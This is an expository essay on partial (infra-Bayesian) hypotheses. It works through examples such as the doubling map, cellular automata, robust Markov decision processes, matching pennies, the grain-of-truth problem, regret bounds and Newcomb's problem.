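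Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, also divides a theory of the universe into initial conditions and a rule for how the state evolves. To predict what somebody will see, the theory must also include the observer's location and, in realistic cases, the random noise and the limits of the observer's perception. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, apply this division to cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule. They note that once the rule is fixed, only the initial conditions are left open. They treat theories of physics similarly, and allow an incomplete theory to leave part of the evolution open as well.

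### All distributions over starting states

Let S be the set of possible states, T the law, which turns a state s into the next state T(s), and g the observation rule, so that an observer sees g(s) when the state is s. A starting state s then produces the observations g(s), g(T(s)), g(T(T(s))) and so on. If the starting state has distribution μ, let P_μ be the resulting distribution over sequences of observations. The hypothesis is the set

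M = { P_μ : μ is any distribution over S }

Mixing two distributions over starting states mixes the distributions over observations in the same proportions, so M is convex. It is also closed if S is finite, and in many infinite cases. On AXRP, Kosoy described the general method, in which a hypothesis contains every distribution confined to a given set of possible outcomes. Any set can be used. Combining two such hypotheses means keeping only the outcomes that both allow. For example, a sequence that repeats every four bits and every six bits must repeat every two.

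The lower expectation of a bet under M is its payoff from the worst single starting state. If the law involves no chance, each observation rules out the starting states that would have produced something else and leaves every distribution over the remaining ones. The coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 also fits this form if the bias is treated as a hidden state that never changes. But its tosses are random, so no run of heads rules out either bias.

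The hypothesis must include the observation rule as well as the law. Kosoy told Filan that the laws of physics alone don't predict what an agent will see, because they describe fields and particles rather than the pixels of a camera. Specifying the observer's location takes few bits. Hutter estimates 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among the planets and 33 bits for one person among seven billion. Kosoy and Appel expect the full translation from physics to observations to take more bits than the laws themselves, but far fewer than an exact state of the universe. Leaving the starting state open therefore removes the longest part of the description.

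### A sequence that repeats

Suppose a sequence of bits repeats with a known period k. The state is the next k bits. At each step, the observer sees the first bit and the law moves it to the end. There are 2^k possible starting states, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. After k observations only one is left, so every later bit is known.

In the betting game used for the paired bits, a right guess gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the period is 8, the agent passes on the first eight bits and wins on all the others, so it secures 992 over 1,000 bits. If the period is a million, the rule is just as true, but the agent secures nothing in the first 1,000 bits.

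An agent that does not know the period can use a specialist for each possible one. After the first k bits, specialist k predicts that each bit will equal the bit k places earlier. If specialist k has a starting weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the specialist for period 8 starts with a weight of 1/72. If 8 is the true period, the agent's total log loss on the bits after the eighth is at most ln 72, or about 4.3, so it can give the correct value a probability of ½ or less at most six times on those bits.

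### The doubling map

Any number between 0 and 1 can be written in binary, for example 0.1011001110…. Doubling the number and dropping the whole part removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left, which gives 0.011001110…. This rule is called the doubling map, and it is a standard example of chaos. We take the state to be the infinite string of digits, to keep the observation rule simple.

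An observer who sees only the first digit of each state reads the starting string one digit at a time. Any sequence of 0s and 1s could be the starting string, so M contains every distribution over sequences. The law is deterministic and the observer knows it exactly, but it doesn't help predict the next digit. Even after a million digits, a ticket on either value of the next digit has a lower expectation of 0.

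Hutter gives a more extreme example of a true theory that predicts nothing. The binary numbers written one after another, 1 10 11 100 101…, contain every finite string of bits. If the universe is finite and can be coded in bits, one of those strings is a digital film of the whole universe, so a very short program generates a perfect description of it. But the program helps only someone who knows where in the sequence to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as the film. Like the observer of single digits, a reader who starts at an unknown place cannot predict the next bit, because either bit may follow any string read so far.

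Knowing the doubling map is much more useful to an agent that sees ten digits at a time. After the reading 1011001110, the next reading must be 011001110 followed by a 0 or a 1, so only two of the 1,024 possible readings remain. If the agent wins $1 for naming the next reading, it can choose between those two with a fair, secret coin and guarantee itself 50 cents on average. Without knowing the map, it could choose at random among all 1,024 readings and guarantee itself an average of about a tenth of a cent.

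This advantage disappears after ten steps, because the observer knows only 10 − k of the digits in the reading k steps ahead. Ten digits locate the number to within 1/1,024, and every step doubles the uncertainty. To know even the first digit 100 steps ahead, the observer would need to see 101 digits now, which means measuring the number to within about 4 · 10^−31.

### A cellular automaton seen through a window

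Another example is an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. The observer knows this rule and sees 101 consecutive cells.

One step ahead, the rule and the visible cells determine 99 of the 101 values. The two cells at the edges depend on neighbours that the observer cannot see. Two steps ahead, this uncertainty has spread one cell further inwards from each side, and in general the observer can work out

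101 − 2k

cells k steps ahead. That is 81 cells for ten steps, one cell for 50 steps and none for 51. Kosoy and Appel use the same fact in the other direction, by defining the set of cells needed to compute one cell at a later time. For an automaton in which only immediate neighbours matter, that set reaches k cells to either side. The middle cell of the window can be computed 50 steps ahead because its set then just fills the window. Unseen cells influence the window from its edges, much as cars drive into the range of a robot's sensors.

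Suppose the agent will receive $1 for every 1 in the window ten steps from now, and that 40 of the 81 cells it can compute will be 1s. The other 20 cells may take any values, so the payment will be between $40 and $60, and its lower expectation is $40. The agent knows whether a ticket on the middle cell 50 steps ahead is worth its full price or nothing. A ticket on an edge cell one step ahead has a lower expectation of 0.

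Under other rules, unseen cells can affect the observed ones more slowly. If every cell keeps its value, the observer knows all 101 cells forever. If every cell copies its neighbour on the right, the unknown part grows only from that side, and the observer knows 101 − k cells after k steps. This second automaton is the doubling map with readings of 101 digits.

Watching for longer also helps. Under the original rule, the observer can deduce the unseen neighbour's previous value from each new edge value, and so reconstruct the starting row outwards, two cells per step. But on an endless row, the next edge values always depend on two more cells that it has not reached, so it can only ever forecast 99 of the next 101 values.

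If the row is instead a closed ring of 201 cells, only 100 cells are unseen. After 50 steps the observer has reconstructed all of them and can compute the ring's entire future, just as an observer of the repeating sequence can predict the rest of it after its first period.

### What makes a known law useful

Hutter compares partial theories by adding each theory's length to the length of a table of the bits it fails to predict. The size of that table also shows how much a law leaves undetermined when its starting state is unknown. The following figures are for 1,000 steps, with forecasts made one step ahead.

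| System and what the observer sees | Bits observed | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence with period 8, one bit | 1,000 | 8 |
| Doubling map, one digit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Doubling map, ten digits | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| Automaton on an endless row, 101 cells | 101,000 | 2,099 |
| Automaton on a ring of 201 cells, 101 cells | 101,000 | 201 |

The two rows for the doubling map differ only in how much of the state each reading reveals. The two rows for the automaton share a rule and a window, but only the ring eventually runs out of unseen state. A law is useful for prediction if the observations reveal much of the state and the rest is slow to affect later observations.

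The table is of little use for judging an agent that must commit further ahead. The observer of ten digits would gain nothing from the doubling map if it had to bet ten steps in advance. A model's usefulness also depends on what the agent is rewarded for. Hutter mentions that a model of the solar system can predict the positions of planets while leaving the positions of cars undefined. Such a model can help a navigator who steers by the planets, but not a pedestrian who needs to avoid cars.

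### Putting a prior on the starting state

A Bayesian would complete the hypothesis by giving each starting state a probability. This works well for the sequence with period 8. If the prior gives some weight to all 256 starting states, the Bayesian will be certain of the true one after eight bits, even if its initial weight was one in a billion. A bad prior can therefore lose money only on the first eight bets, and a good one may gain some on them. The unseen part of the ring has 2^100 possible states, far too many to list, but a Bayesian whose prior excludes none of them will also be certain of the true one after 50 steps.

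For the doubling map, the natural prior treats all numbers between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This makes the digits independent fair coin flips, so seeing one digit never changes the forecast for another. An agent that has this prior and sees one digit at a time accepts every bet on "1" at odds of 1.1 to 1, whatever digits it has seen, like the Bayesian who took the free bits for fair coin flips. If only 30% of the digits in the starting string are 1s, the agent loses 370 over 1,000 one-unit bets. An agent that leaves the starting state open declines the bets. A Bayesian could instead use a prior that lets it learn the frequency of 1s, but a starting string with blocks of doubling length would mislead it, as in the coin example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

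If the agent is certain of the law, a wrong prior over starting states doesn't affect forecasts that the law and the observations determine, because every starting state that fits the observations leads to the same forecast. But when the agent also has to learn the law, wrong assumptions about the open part can keep the agent from finding the regular part, as they did with the copying rule.

Suppose the window on the automaton shows only three cells. A Bayesian compares the true rule with the hypothesis that every cell is a fair coin flip at every step. The true rule requires a prior for the unseen cells, and the Bayesian assumes that each independently started as a 1 with probability 0.9. In fact they all started as 0s. At every step, the true rule predicts the middle cell with certainty, but the prior gives each of the two edge values a probability of 0.1. Together the three values have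 a probability of 0.01, against 0.125 under the coin-flip hypothesis. The odds against the true rule grow by a factor of 12.5 per step and reach about 90 billion to 1 after ten steps. The Bayesian ends up giving each value of the middle cell a probability of about ½, although the true rule determines it.

With 101 visible cells, the same bad prior is harmless, because the true rule now predicts 99 cells per step with certainty and each step multiplies the odds in its favour by more than 10^28. The harm a bad prior does therefore depends on how much of each observation is regular. A specialist that forecasts only the cells the rule determines avoids this harm in both windows.

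### When physics supplies the prior

The obvious reply is that physics often provides a prior over starting states as well as laws. Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of heat and gases by treating all microscopic states that fit a few large-scale facts, such as volume and energy, as equally likely. Without such an assumption, very little about everyday matter follows from Newton's laws. Some arrangements of the molecules in a sealed room would make all the air gather in one corner within a minute. If any starting state is allowed, a ticket that pays $1 if the air does not gather there has a lower expectation of 0. Under the usual prior, the chance that even 100 molecules are all in the left half of the room at a given moment is less than one in 10^30. Refusing to bet on the air staying spread out would be absurd, so the prior is clearly better here.

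The philosophers Barry Loewer and David Albert extend this reasoning to the whole universe. The podcast Mindscape describes their theory, the Mentaculus, as a "probability map of the world" that connects microscopic physics to time and causation. The theory combines the laws of motion, a very low-entropy (highly ordered) beginning, and a uniform distribution over the microscopic states that fit such a beginning. If they are right, there is a complete hypothesis about everything that happens, and an agent leaves the starting state without probabilities only because its ability to use that hypothesis is limited.

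A physical prior also does not have to be exactly right. In the doubling map, we can assume only that the starting number has a probability density whose slope is nowhere steeper than 2, instead of assuming that all numbers are equally likely. These densities form a closed convex set, so this is again a partial hypothesis. Before the observer has seen any digits, the chance that digit n is a 1 then differs from ½ by at most 1/2^(n+1).

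| Digit | Any starting distribution | Slope of at most 2 | All numbers equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.484 to 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.5 |

The doubling map stretches small intervals until any smooth density looks flat. An agent that knows only that the density is smooth in this sense can safely accept the bet on "1" at odds of 1.1 to 1 for the fifth digit and every later one, provided it places the bets in advance. It should decline the bet for the first four. For many quantities in physics, almost every reasonable prior likewise gives the same answer, which seems to be the best defence of using priors there.

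The defence fails when the distribution over starting states is not smooth. For example, someone who sets the starting state by hand can choose 1/3, whose binary digits alternate forever, but a smooth density gives that number a probability of zero. Even the low-entropy beginning of the universe has no exact boundary, so many slightly different distributions fit it equally well. Kosoy's objection on AXRP to assuming that the world settles down is weaker here, because in the Mentaculus the universe begins far from equilibrium.

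Norton (2008), in *There are No Universal Rules for Induction*, argues that some physical systems are indeterministic without being probabilistic, and that Bayesians cannot responsibly analyse them. His best-known example is a ball at rest on the exact top of a dome with a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever, or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, and they give none of these outcomes a probability. The dome is an idealization that nobody could build, but it shows that the future can remain open even if an agent knows both the law and the starting state.

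A learner can keep both the physical prior and the open starting state on its list without choosing between them in advance. In the doubling map, it could bet on "1" at odds of 1.1 to 1 until its net losses reach 50, then stop for good. If the digits behave like fair coin flips, it gains 0.05 per bet on average and has only about a 1% chance of ever stopping. If the prior is wrong, it loses at most about 50, however many digits follow.

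## Environments that contain people and other agents

People and other agents keep making choices that can depend on what the agent has done, whereas an unknown starting state is fixed before anything happens. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that moves objects, cleans and cooks. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well. The robot's model has only a set of possible distributions for the people in the house, because earlier dealings with the robot may change their behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

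The self-driving car in the second example needs both kinds of model for the same objects. Physical laws and common driving habits make the movement of other cars partly predictable, but the quirks of individual drivers do not fit any fixed probabilities. New vehicles also keep entering the car's sensor range, and the chances of meeting each kind of vehicle vary by day and place.

### A person in the corridor

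Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by two routes. Route A takes 2 minutes, plus 5 more if a person blocks the corridor. Route B always takes 4 minutes. If the hypothesis does not specify the person's behaviour, the worst case for route A is 7 minutes, so the robot takes route B.

If the hypothesis also includes a limit on how often people block the corridor, say at most one time in five on average, the expected time for route A is at most 2 + 0.2 · 5 = 3 minutes, which is better than route B's 4 minutes. The two routes tie when the chance of a block is 0.4, since 2 + 0.4 · 5 = 4. Any upper limit below 40% therefore changes the robot's decision to route A, and tightening the limit further lowers the bound on its expected time without changing the decision.

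The words "on average" can mean two things here. If the chance of a block is at most 0.2 on every trip, whatever happened before, the expected time for each trip is at most 3 minutes. If the hypothesis limits only the total, say to 20 blocked trips in 100, the chance that a person blocks the next trip may be 1. Always taking route A then takes at most 200 + 20 · 5 = 300 minutes for the 100 trips, compared with 400 for route B, but a robot with one urgent trip should take route B.

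The limit must also apply to the robot's trips through the corridor. If people step out to look when they hear it coming, counting how often they stand in the corridor while the robot is elsewhere does not support the hypothesis.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in one of several states and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. A robust Markov decision process has a credal set M(h, s, a) in place of those probabilities, for each step h, state s and action a. As in a robust bandit, nature picks the distribution. Working backwards from the last step gives the most that the agent can secure from each state:

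V_h(s) = max over a of min over P in M(h, s, a) of E_P(r + V_{h+1}(s′))

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state.

For example, suppose that after one minute on route A the robot can see whether a person is in the way. If the corridor is clear, the robot needs 1 more minute. If it is blocked, waiting and then finishing the route takes 6 more minutes, while going back and using route B takes 1 + 4 = 5, so the robot should go back. With the person's behaviour left open, route A now takes at most 1 + 5 = 6 minutes instead of 7, which is still longer than route B's 4. If the chance of a block is at most 0.2, the expected time on route A is at most 1 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 = 2.8 minutes. The two routes now have equal expected times when the chance of a block is 0.5, rather than 0.4 as before.

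Most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that engineers train an agent in a simulation and then use it in the physical world. The simulation supplies one distribution for each state and action, and the credal set contains all distributions within some distance of it. Appel and Kosoy drop this assumption because it requires an accurate simulation. In their setting, the agent learns from the real environment and doesn't know the credal sets in advance.

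They also note that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a zero-sum game between two players, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player chooses the action and the other chooses the distribution from the credal set. A hypothesis about people therefore has the same mathematical form as one about an opponent, even though the people in the corridor are not trying to delay the robot.

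### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the agent's expected gain is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, independently in each round. The agent may know a lot or a little about this. Every statement in the table is true of the opponent.

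| What the agent knows about q | Best policy | Gain secured per round |
|---|---|---|
| only the rules of the game | fair coin | 0 |
| at most 0.8 | fair coin | 0 |
| between 0.45 and 0.75 | fair coin | 0 |
| at least 0.6 | always heads | 0.2 |
| between 0.6 and 0.8 | always heads | 0.2 |
| exactly 0.7 | always heads | 0.4 |

In general, if q lies between l and u, the agent can guarantee itself the largest of 0, 2l − 1 and 1 − 2u per round. A statement about the opponent raises this guarantee only if it puts the whole range on one side of ½. Learning that q is at least 0.6 raises it from 0 to 0.2, and then learning that q is exactly 0.7 raises it to 0.4. Learning that q is at most 0.8 doesn't raise it, either alone or in addition to "at least 0.6".

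These figures are again lower bounds on the average gain. An agent that knows only that q is at least 0.6 always shows heads, and against this opponent it averages 0.4, as much as an agent that knows q exactly. Knowing q exactly helps only if the agent has another choice to make, such as whether to play. If each round has a fee of 0.3, the agent with the weaker hypothesis declines to play, because it can be sure of an average gain of only 0.2 before the fee. The agent that knows q exactly plays and gains 0.1 per round on average after the fee.

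A rule about patterns can help an agent more than a rule about frequencies. Suppose a different opponent never shows tails twice in a row, and the agent knows nothing else. After a round of tails, the agent shows heads and is certain to win 1. In all other rounds, it shows heads with probability 2/3. If the opponent then shows heads, the agent gains 1/3 on average. If the opponent shows tails, the agent loses 1/3 on average but wins 1 in the next round, for an average total of 2/3 over the two rounds. Over a long match, this policy secures an average of 1/3 per round whatever the opponent does, and no other policy secures more. If the agent used a fair coin in those other rounds, the opponent could hold its average to 0 by showing heads every time.

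As with the bets on free bits, a random choice helps only if the opponent cannot foresee it. A robust Markov decision process with the actions "heads" and "tails" doesn't express this condition. Nature picks its distribution after the agent has acted, so it can always show the other side, and the maximin value is −1 instead of 0. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. The adversary in Appel and Kosoy's setting can respond to the action the learner actually takes, so their benchmark is the value of a turn-based game.

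A designer can still represent simultaneous moves by treating the choice of p as the action. The credal set for p contains every distribution over pairs of coins in which the agent's coin shows heads with probability p, whatever the opponent's coin shows. This condition is linear for a fixed p, so the set is convex. The action p = ½ has a lower expectation of 0.

### The grain of truth problem

An agent that knows only the rules might try to learn a complete model of its opponent. This is easy if the opponent tosses a biased coin, but much harder if the opponent is also learning, because each player's best strategy then depends on a forecast of the other's. If neither player randomized and each learned to forecast the other perfectly, the agent would match in every round and the opponent would mismatch in every round, which is impossible. More generally, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism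 for AI Alignment* points out that two agents cannot model each other perfectly, since each would then also have a perfect model of itself.

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game who see each other's actions come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The result assumes that each player starts with a belief that gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. Alice and Bob lack this grain of truth if the best strategy against their class lies outside it.

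*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts Kalai and Lehrer's example of a class that avoids this. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t or until anybody defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also contains the same strategy without a deadline. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start just before that, and the class contains this strategy too. The class therefore contains its own best responses, but it is tiny and suits only one known game.

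The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive weight. Impossibility theorems from 1997 onwards suggested that no rich class in between would work either. The first rich classes that do work appeared more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and they use reflective oracles, the imaginary devices in Kusum's theorem.

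Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable prior over the class. Two programs can reason about each other without an endless regress because each queries the oracle about what the other will do instead of simulating it. The oracle also supplies the randomness that matching pennies needs. A player's program queries the oracle about whether heads or tails has the higher expected value, and if the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

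Bayesian players whose beliefs cover this class come to play a known repeated game almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they may never learn enough, because they can believe that exploring is too dangerous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The resulting strategies are limit-computable, which means that a computer can approximate them better and better but can't determine how close it has come.

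*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and a variant called reflective universal inductors, for agents that predict their own future actions and those of others.

Wyeth and colleagues call their result a general solution, but Kosoy and Pathak, who know of this progress, still consider the problem open. The disagreement seems to depend largely on what counts as a natural class. All players must consult the same oracle, which in effect selects one consistent set of mutual beliefs for all of them, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that their equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that a shared oracle is natural. The construction shows that a rich class with a grain of truth can exist, but it doesn't give two separately built programs a way to learn about each other in a reasonable time.

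Partial hypotheses avoid the circularity because a statement such as "at least 60% heads" can be true of an opponent no matter how complex it is. In matching pennies, two players who know only the rules can both guarantee themselves an expected payoff of 0 in the same game, and neither needs a model of the other.

In games where both sides can gain, this caution may lower a player's payoff. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. A player who knows only the rules can secure 1 per round by defecting, so two such players earn 1 each instead of 3. A player with the hypothesis "the other cooperates as long as I do" can secure 3 per round by cooperating, even though the hypothesis leaves open what happens after a defection.

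### Learning against an unknown opponent

A learner that starts without knowing which partial hypothesis is true has to find out by acting. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound for robust Markov decision processes that are small enough to list in a table. If there are T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, some algorithm has a regret of at most about

H · √(S³ · A · T)

up to logarithmic and constant factors. The total reward of an episode is scaled to be at most about 1.

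The best earlier bound came from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which studied learners that see the state and their own reward but not the opponent's actions. On the same scale, that bound is about H · (S · A · T²)^(1/3). It grows faster with T than the newer bound but more slowly with the number of states, so the newer bound is smaller only when T exceeds roughly S⁷ · A. The table shows how many ten-step episodes each bound requires before the average shortfall is at most 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

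| Size of the problem | Appel and Kosoy | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| 20 states, 4 actions | 320 million | 80 million |

These are worst-case limits, not forecasts of how long a real robot would need. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally efficient, while Appel and Kosoy's is not.

Both results measure regret against the maximin value. The best policy in hindsight would be a more ambitious benchmark, but no learner can match it in such problems. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows this with a simple example. In each episode, the opponent chooses H bits by tossing a fair coin, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the last bit, so no learner can average more than ½. After all the episodes, however, one could write a policy as a table that lists the last bit for each string of earlier bits.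 If there were fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, most of the strings that occurred did so only once, so this policy would have been right at least three quarters of the time on average. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least T/4 over T episodes against the best policy in hindsight. With 32 bits, this bound holds for about a billion episodes.

One might object that a huge table is an unfair standard. Tian and colleagues proved that the difficulty remains even if the comparison is with policies that look only at the current state, and this is the lower bound that Appel and Kosoy cite. The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. A secret string of H bits stays the same in every episode. At each step, the learner is in one of two states and has two actions, and it earns the high reward at the end only if every action was right. The opponent relabels the states at random in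 each episode, so the states reveal nothing about whether the learner is still on the right path. The learner has to try combinations one after another, as if it were playing a slot machine with 2^H arms. Its regret is at least of the order of

min(√(2^H · T), T)

There are about a million combinations for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40. The maximin benchmark avoids this problem because the opponent could have kept the learner off the path whatever the learner did. A learner that never opens the lock has no regret against the maximin value, so this benchmark can be very easy to meet.

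*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) uses a benchmark between the two, a maximin value in which the opponent may use only the strategies it actually used in some episode. In matching pennies, the benchmark is 0.4 per round if the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 in every episode, 0.2 if that probability moves between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0 if it switches between 0.7 and 0.3. In each case, it equals the maximin value of the narrowest range that contains every probability the opponent used. A learner with low regret against this benchmark gains as much as if it had been told that range.

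The algorithm in that paper has regret of order √T if the opponent never changes strategy, and of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues achieved √T regret against every opponent that cannot foresee the learner's random choices. Their algorithm keeps a separate weight for every possible table of future losses, up to a certain precision. A five-step game with two states at each step, played 1,000 times, has more than 10^26 such tables. No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

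### Newcomb's problem

An environment can respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. Aryal and colleagues mention human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car drives, and users who adapt to a recommendation system. A partial hypothesis about such an environment assigns a credal set to each policy, so two policies that take the same action may be assigned different sets.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a small prize, and an opaque box holds either a large prize or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, called one-boxing, or take both, called two-boxing. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. Aryal and colleagues ran their infra-Bayesian program on a version with these payoffs:

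| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. With probability 2α − 1 the prediction follows the agent's policy, and otherwise it is a coin toss. The chance that the opaque box is full is therefore

p · (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A full box adds 10 to the reward, and two-boxing adds 1 whatever the box contains. The expected reward is

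10 · [p · (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = (20α − 11) · p + 11 − 10α

The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of one-boxing, if 20α is greater than 11, where α is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is therefore best when the accuracy is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best below that. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5 on average. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. In the usual version of the problem, with $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005.

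In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy at every accuracy. The result is modest because the program already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and each policy led to a single distribution, so taking the worst case changed nothing. The program succeeded because it let the distribution depend on the policy. Any agent that compared policies with the same formula would have done equally well.

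The worst case starts to matter when the agent doesn't know the predictor's accuracy. If the agent knows only that the accuracy is at least 0.6, one-boxing is the best policy and guarantees an average of 6. If the accuracy may be anything from 0.5 to 1, one-boxing guarantees an average of only 5, the payoff against a predictor that guesses, and two-boxing guarantees 1, the payoff against a perfect predictor. Choosing by a fair coin toss is better than either, because the opaque box is then full half of the time at every accuracy and the agent earns 5.5 on average. This result requires the accuracy to be the same whichever way the coin lands.

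### The causal and evidential readings

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and two-boxing earns 1 more in either case, so a causal agent two-boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by the expected reward given that it takes that action. For an agent that does not randomize, this is 10α for one-boxing and 11 − 10α for two-boxing, so an evidential agent also switches to one-boxing at α = 0.55.

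Aryal and colleagues conclude that the causal agent misses the large reward, and that the evidential agent one-boxes without modelling the causal structure correctly. A causal theorist can reasonably reply to the first point that the simulated agent gives its policy to the environment, which uses it to make the prediction. The choice of policy therefore causes the box to be full or empty, and causal theory applied to that choice gives the same answer as the program. The theories disagree only about an agent that deliberates after the prediction, which the experiment does not test.

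The data that an agent collects can even support the causal view. Suppose the predictor is perfect in the experiment's sense, so that it predicts one-boxing at the same rate p at which the agent one-boxes. If p is ½, the box is full half of the time whichever action the agent takes, so one-boxing earns an average of 5 and two-boxing earns 6. An agent that learns a value for each action will then two-box more often. This lowers both averages, to 1 and 2 when p is 0.1, but two-boxing stays ahead by 1. The agent ends up always two-boxing and earning 1 per round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Bell and others. Agents that learn action values in such environments can settle only on policies that still look best to an agent already following them, and those policies may be far from optimal.

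Evidential theory gives the worse advice in another puzzle, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay.

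Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential theory recommends paying. Causal theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on termites. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses 0.99 · $1,000 + 0.01 · $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner whose policy is to refuse loses $10,000 on average. Comparing whole policies gives the better answer both here and in Newcomb's problem.

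### Letting nature make the prediction

The same post shows how to represent a perfect predictor without a separate rule for every policy. The hypothesis lets nature choose any prediction at the start of an episode. If the agent later contradicts the prediction, the calculation counts this as the best possible outcome for the agent. Nature looks for the worst outcome for the agent, so it has no reason to choose a prediction that the agent will contradict.

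In Newcomb's problem with the payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, a one-boxing agent gets 10 if nature predicts one-boxing. If nature predicts two-boxing, the result is a contradiction, which doesn't count towards the worst case, so the worst case is 10. For a two-boxing agent, the worst case is a correct prediction, which pays 1. The agent therefore one-boxes under the maximin rule. In the termite puzzle, the method gives the correct average losses of $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so the owner refuses to pay.

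The method fails when the agent never gets a chance to contradict a wrong prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. The best policy is to do that. But nature can predict that the agent would take both boxes, and leave the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Under the hypothesis, every policy has an empty large box as its worst case, so the agent sees no advantage in being willing to leave the $1,000.

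The post calls the missing condition pseudocausality. It fails if some worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never occur under the worse policy. When it holds, the agent's optimal loss under the hypothesis approaches the optimal loss in the real problem as the number of episodes grows.

A small amount of noise restores the condition. Suppose the predictor fills the large box with probability 1% even when it predicts the agent will take both boxes. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees a full box contradicts that prediction, so Nature can keep making the wrong prediction only while the box stays empty. The chance that the box stays empty for 500 episodes is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With enough episodes, the policy of leaving the $1,000 becomes optimal under the hypothesis too.

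## Decisions in which part of the outcome is left open

A planner often knows how an action affects some parts of the outcome but has no probabilities for the rest. Kosoy illustrates robust bandits with two decisions of this kind, one about traffic lights and one about medical treatment. In both, each hypothesis specifies some constants that the agent can learn over many rounds.

### Traffic lights

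Suppose an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights every morning and measures traffic quality every evening, for example by travel times and accidents. Events in the city affect the traffic, and drivers adapt their habits to earlier settings. Kosoy suggests starting from a model or simulation of the traffic, making the unknown parameters that stay roughly the same over time part of the hypothesis, and leaving those that can change unpredictably to nature.

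Kosoy's worked version, which she calls extremely simplistic, has three roads. Two lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and the other to the cinema, and a cross road intersects each of them once. Nobody turns at the intersections, so each light only alternates between the leisure drivers and the cross drivers.

Let y_B, y_C and y_D be the numbers of trips to the beach, to the cinema and along the cross road, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected number of cross trips is an unknown constant θ_D. The residents want a fixed amount of leisure on average, so the expected total of beach and cinema trips is another unknown constant, θ_L. How they divide their trips may depend on the weather, the films showing or the light settings themselves, which they know before they leave. The hypothesis for a given pair of constants is the credal set

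{ P : E_P(y_D) = θ_D and E_P(y_B + y_C) = θ_L }

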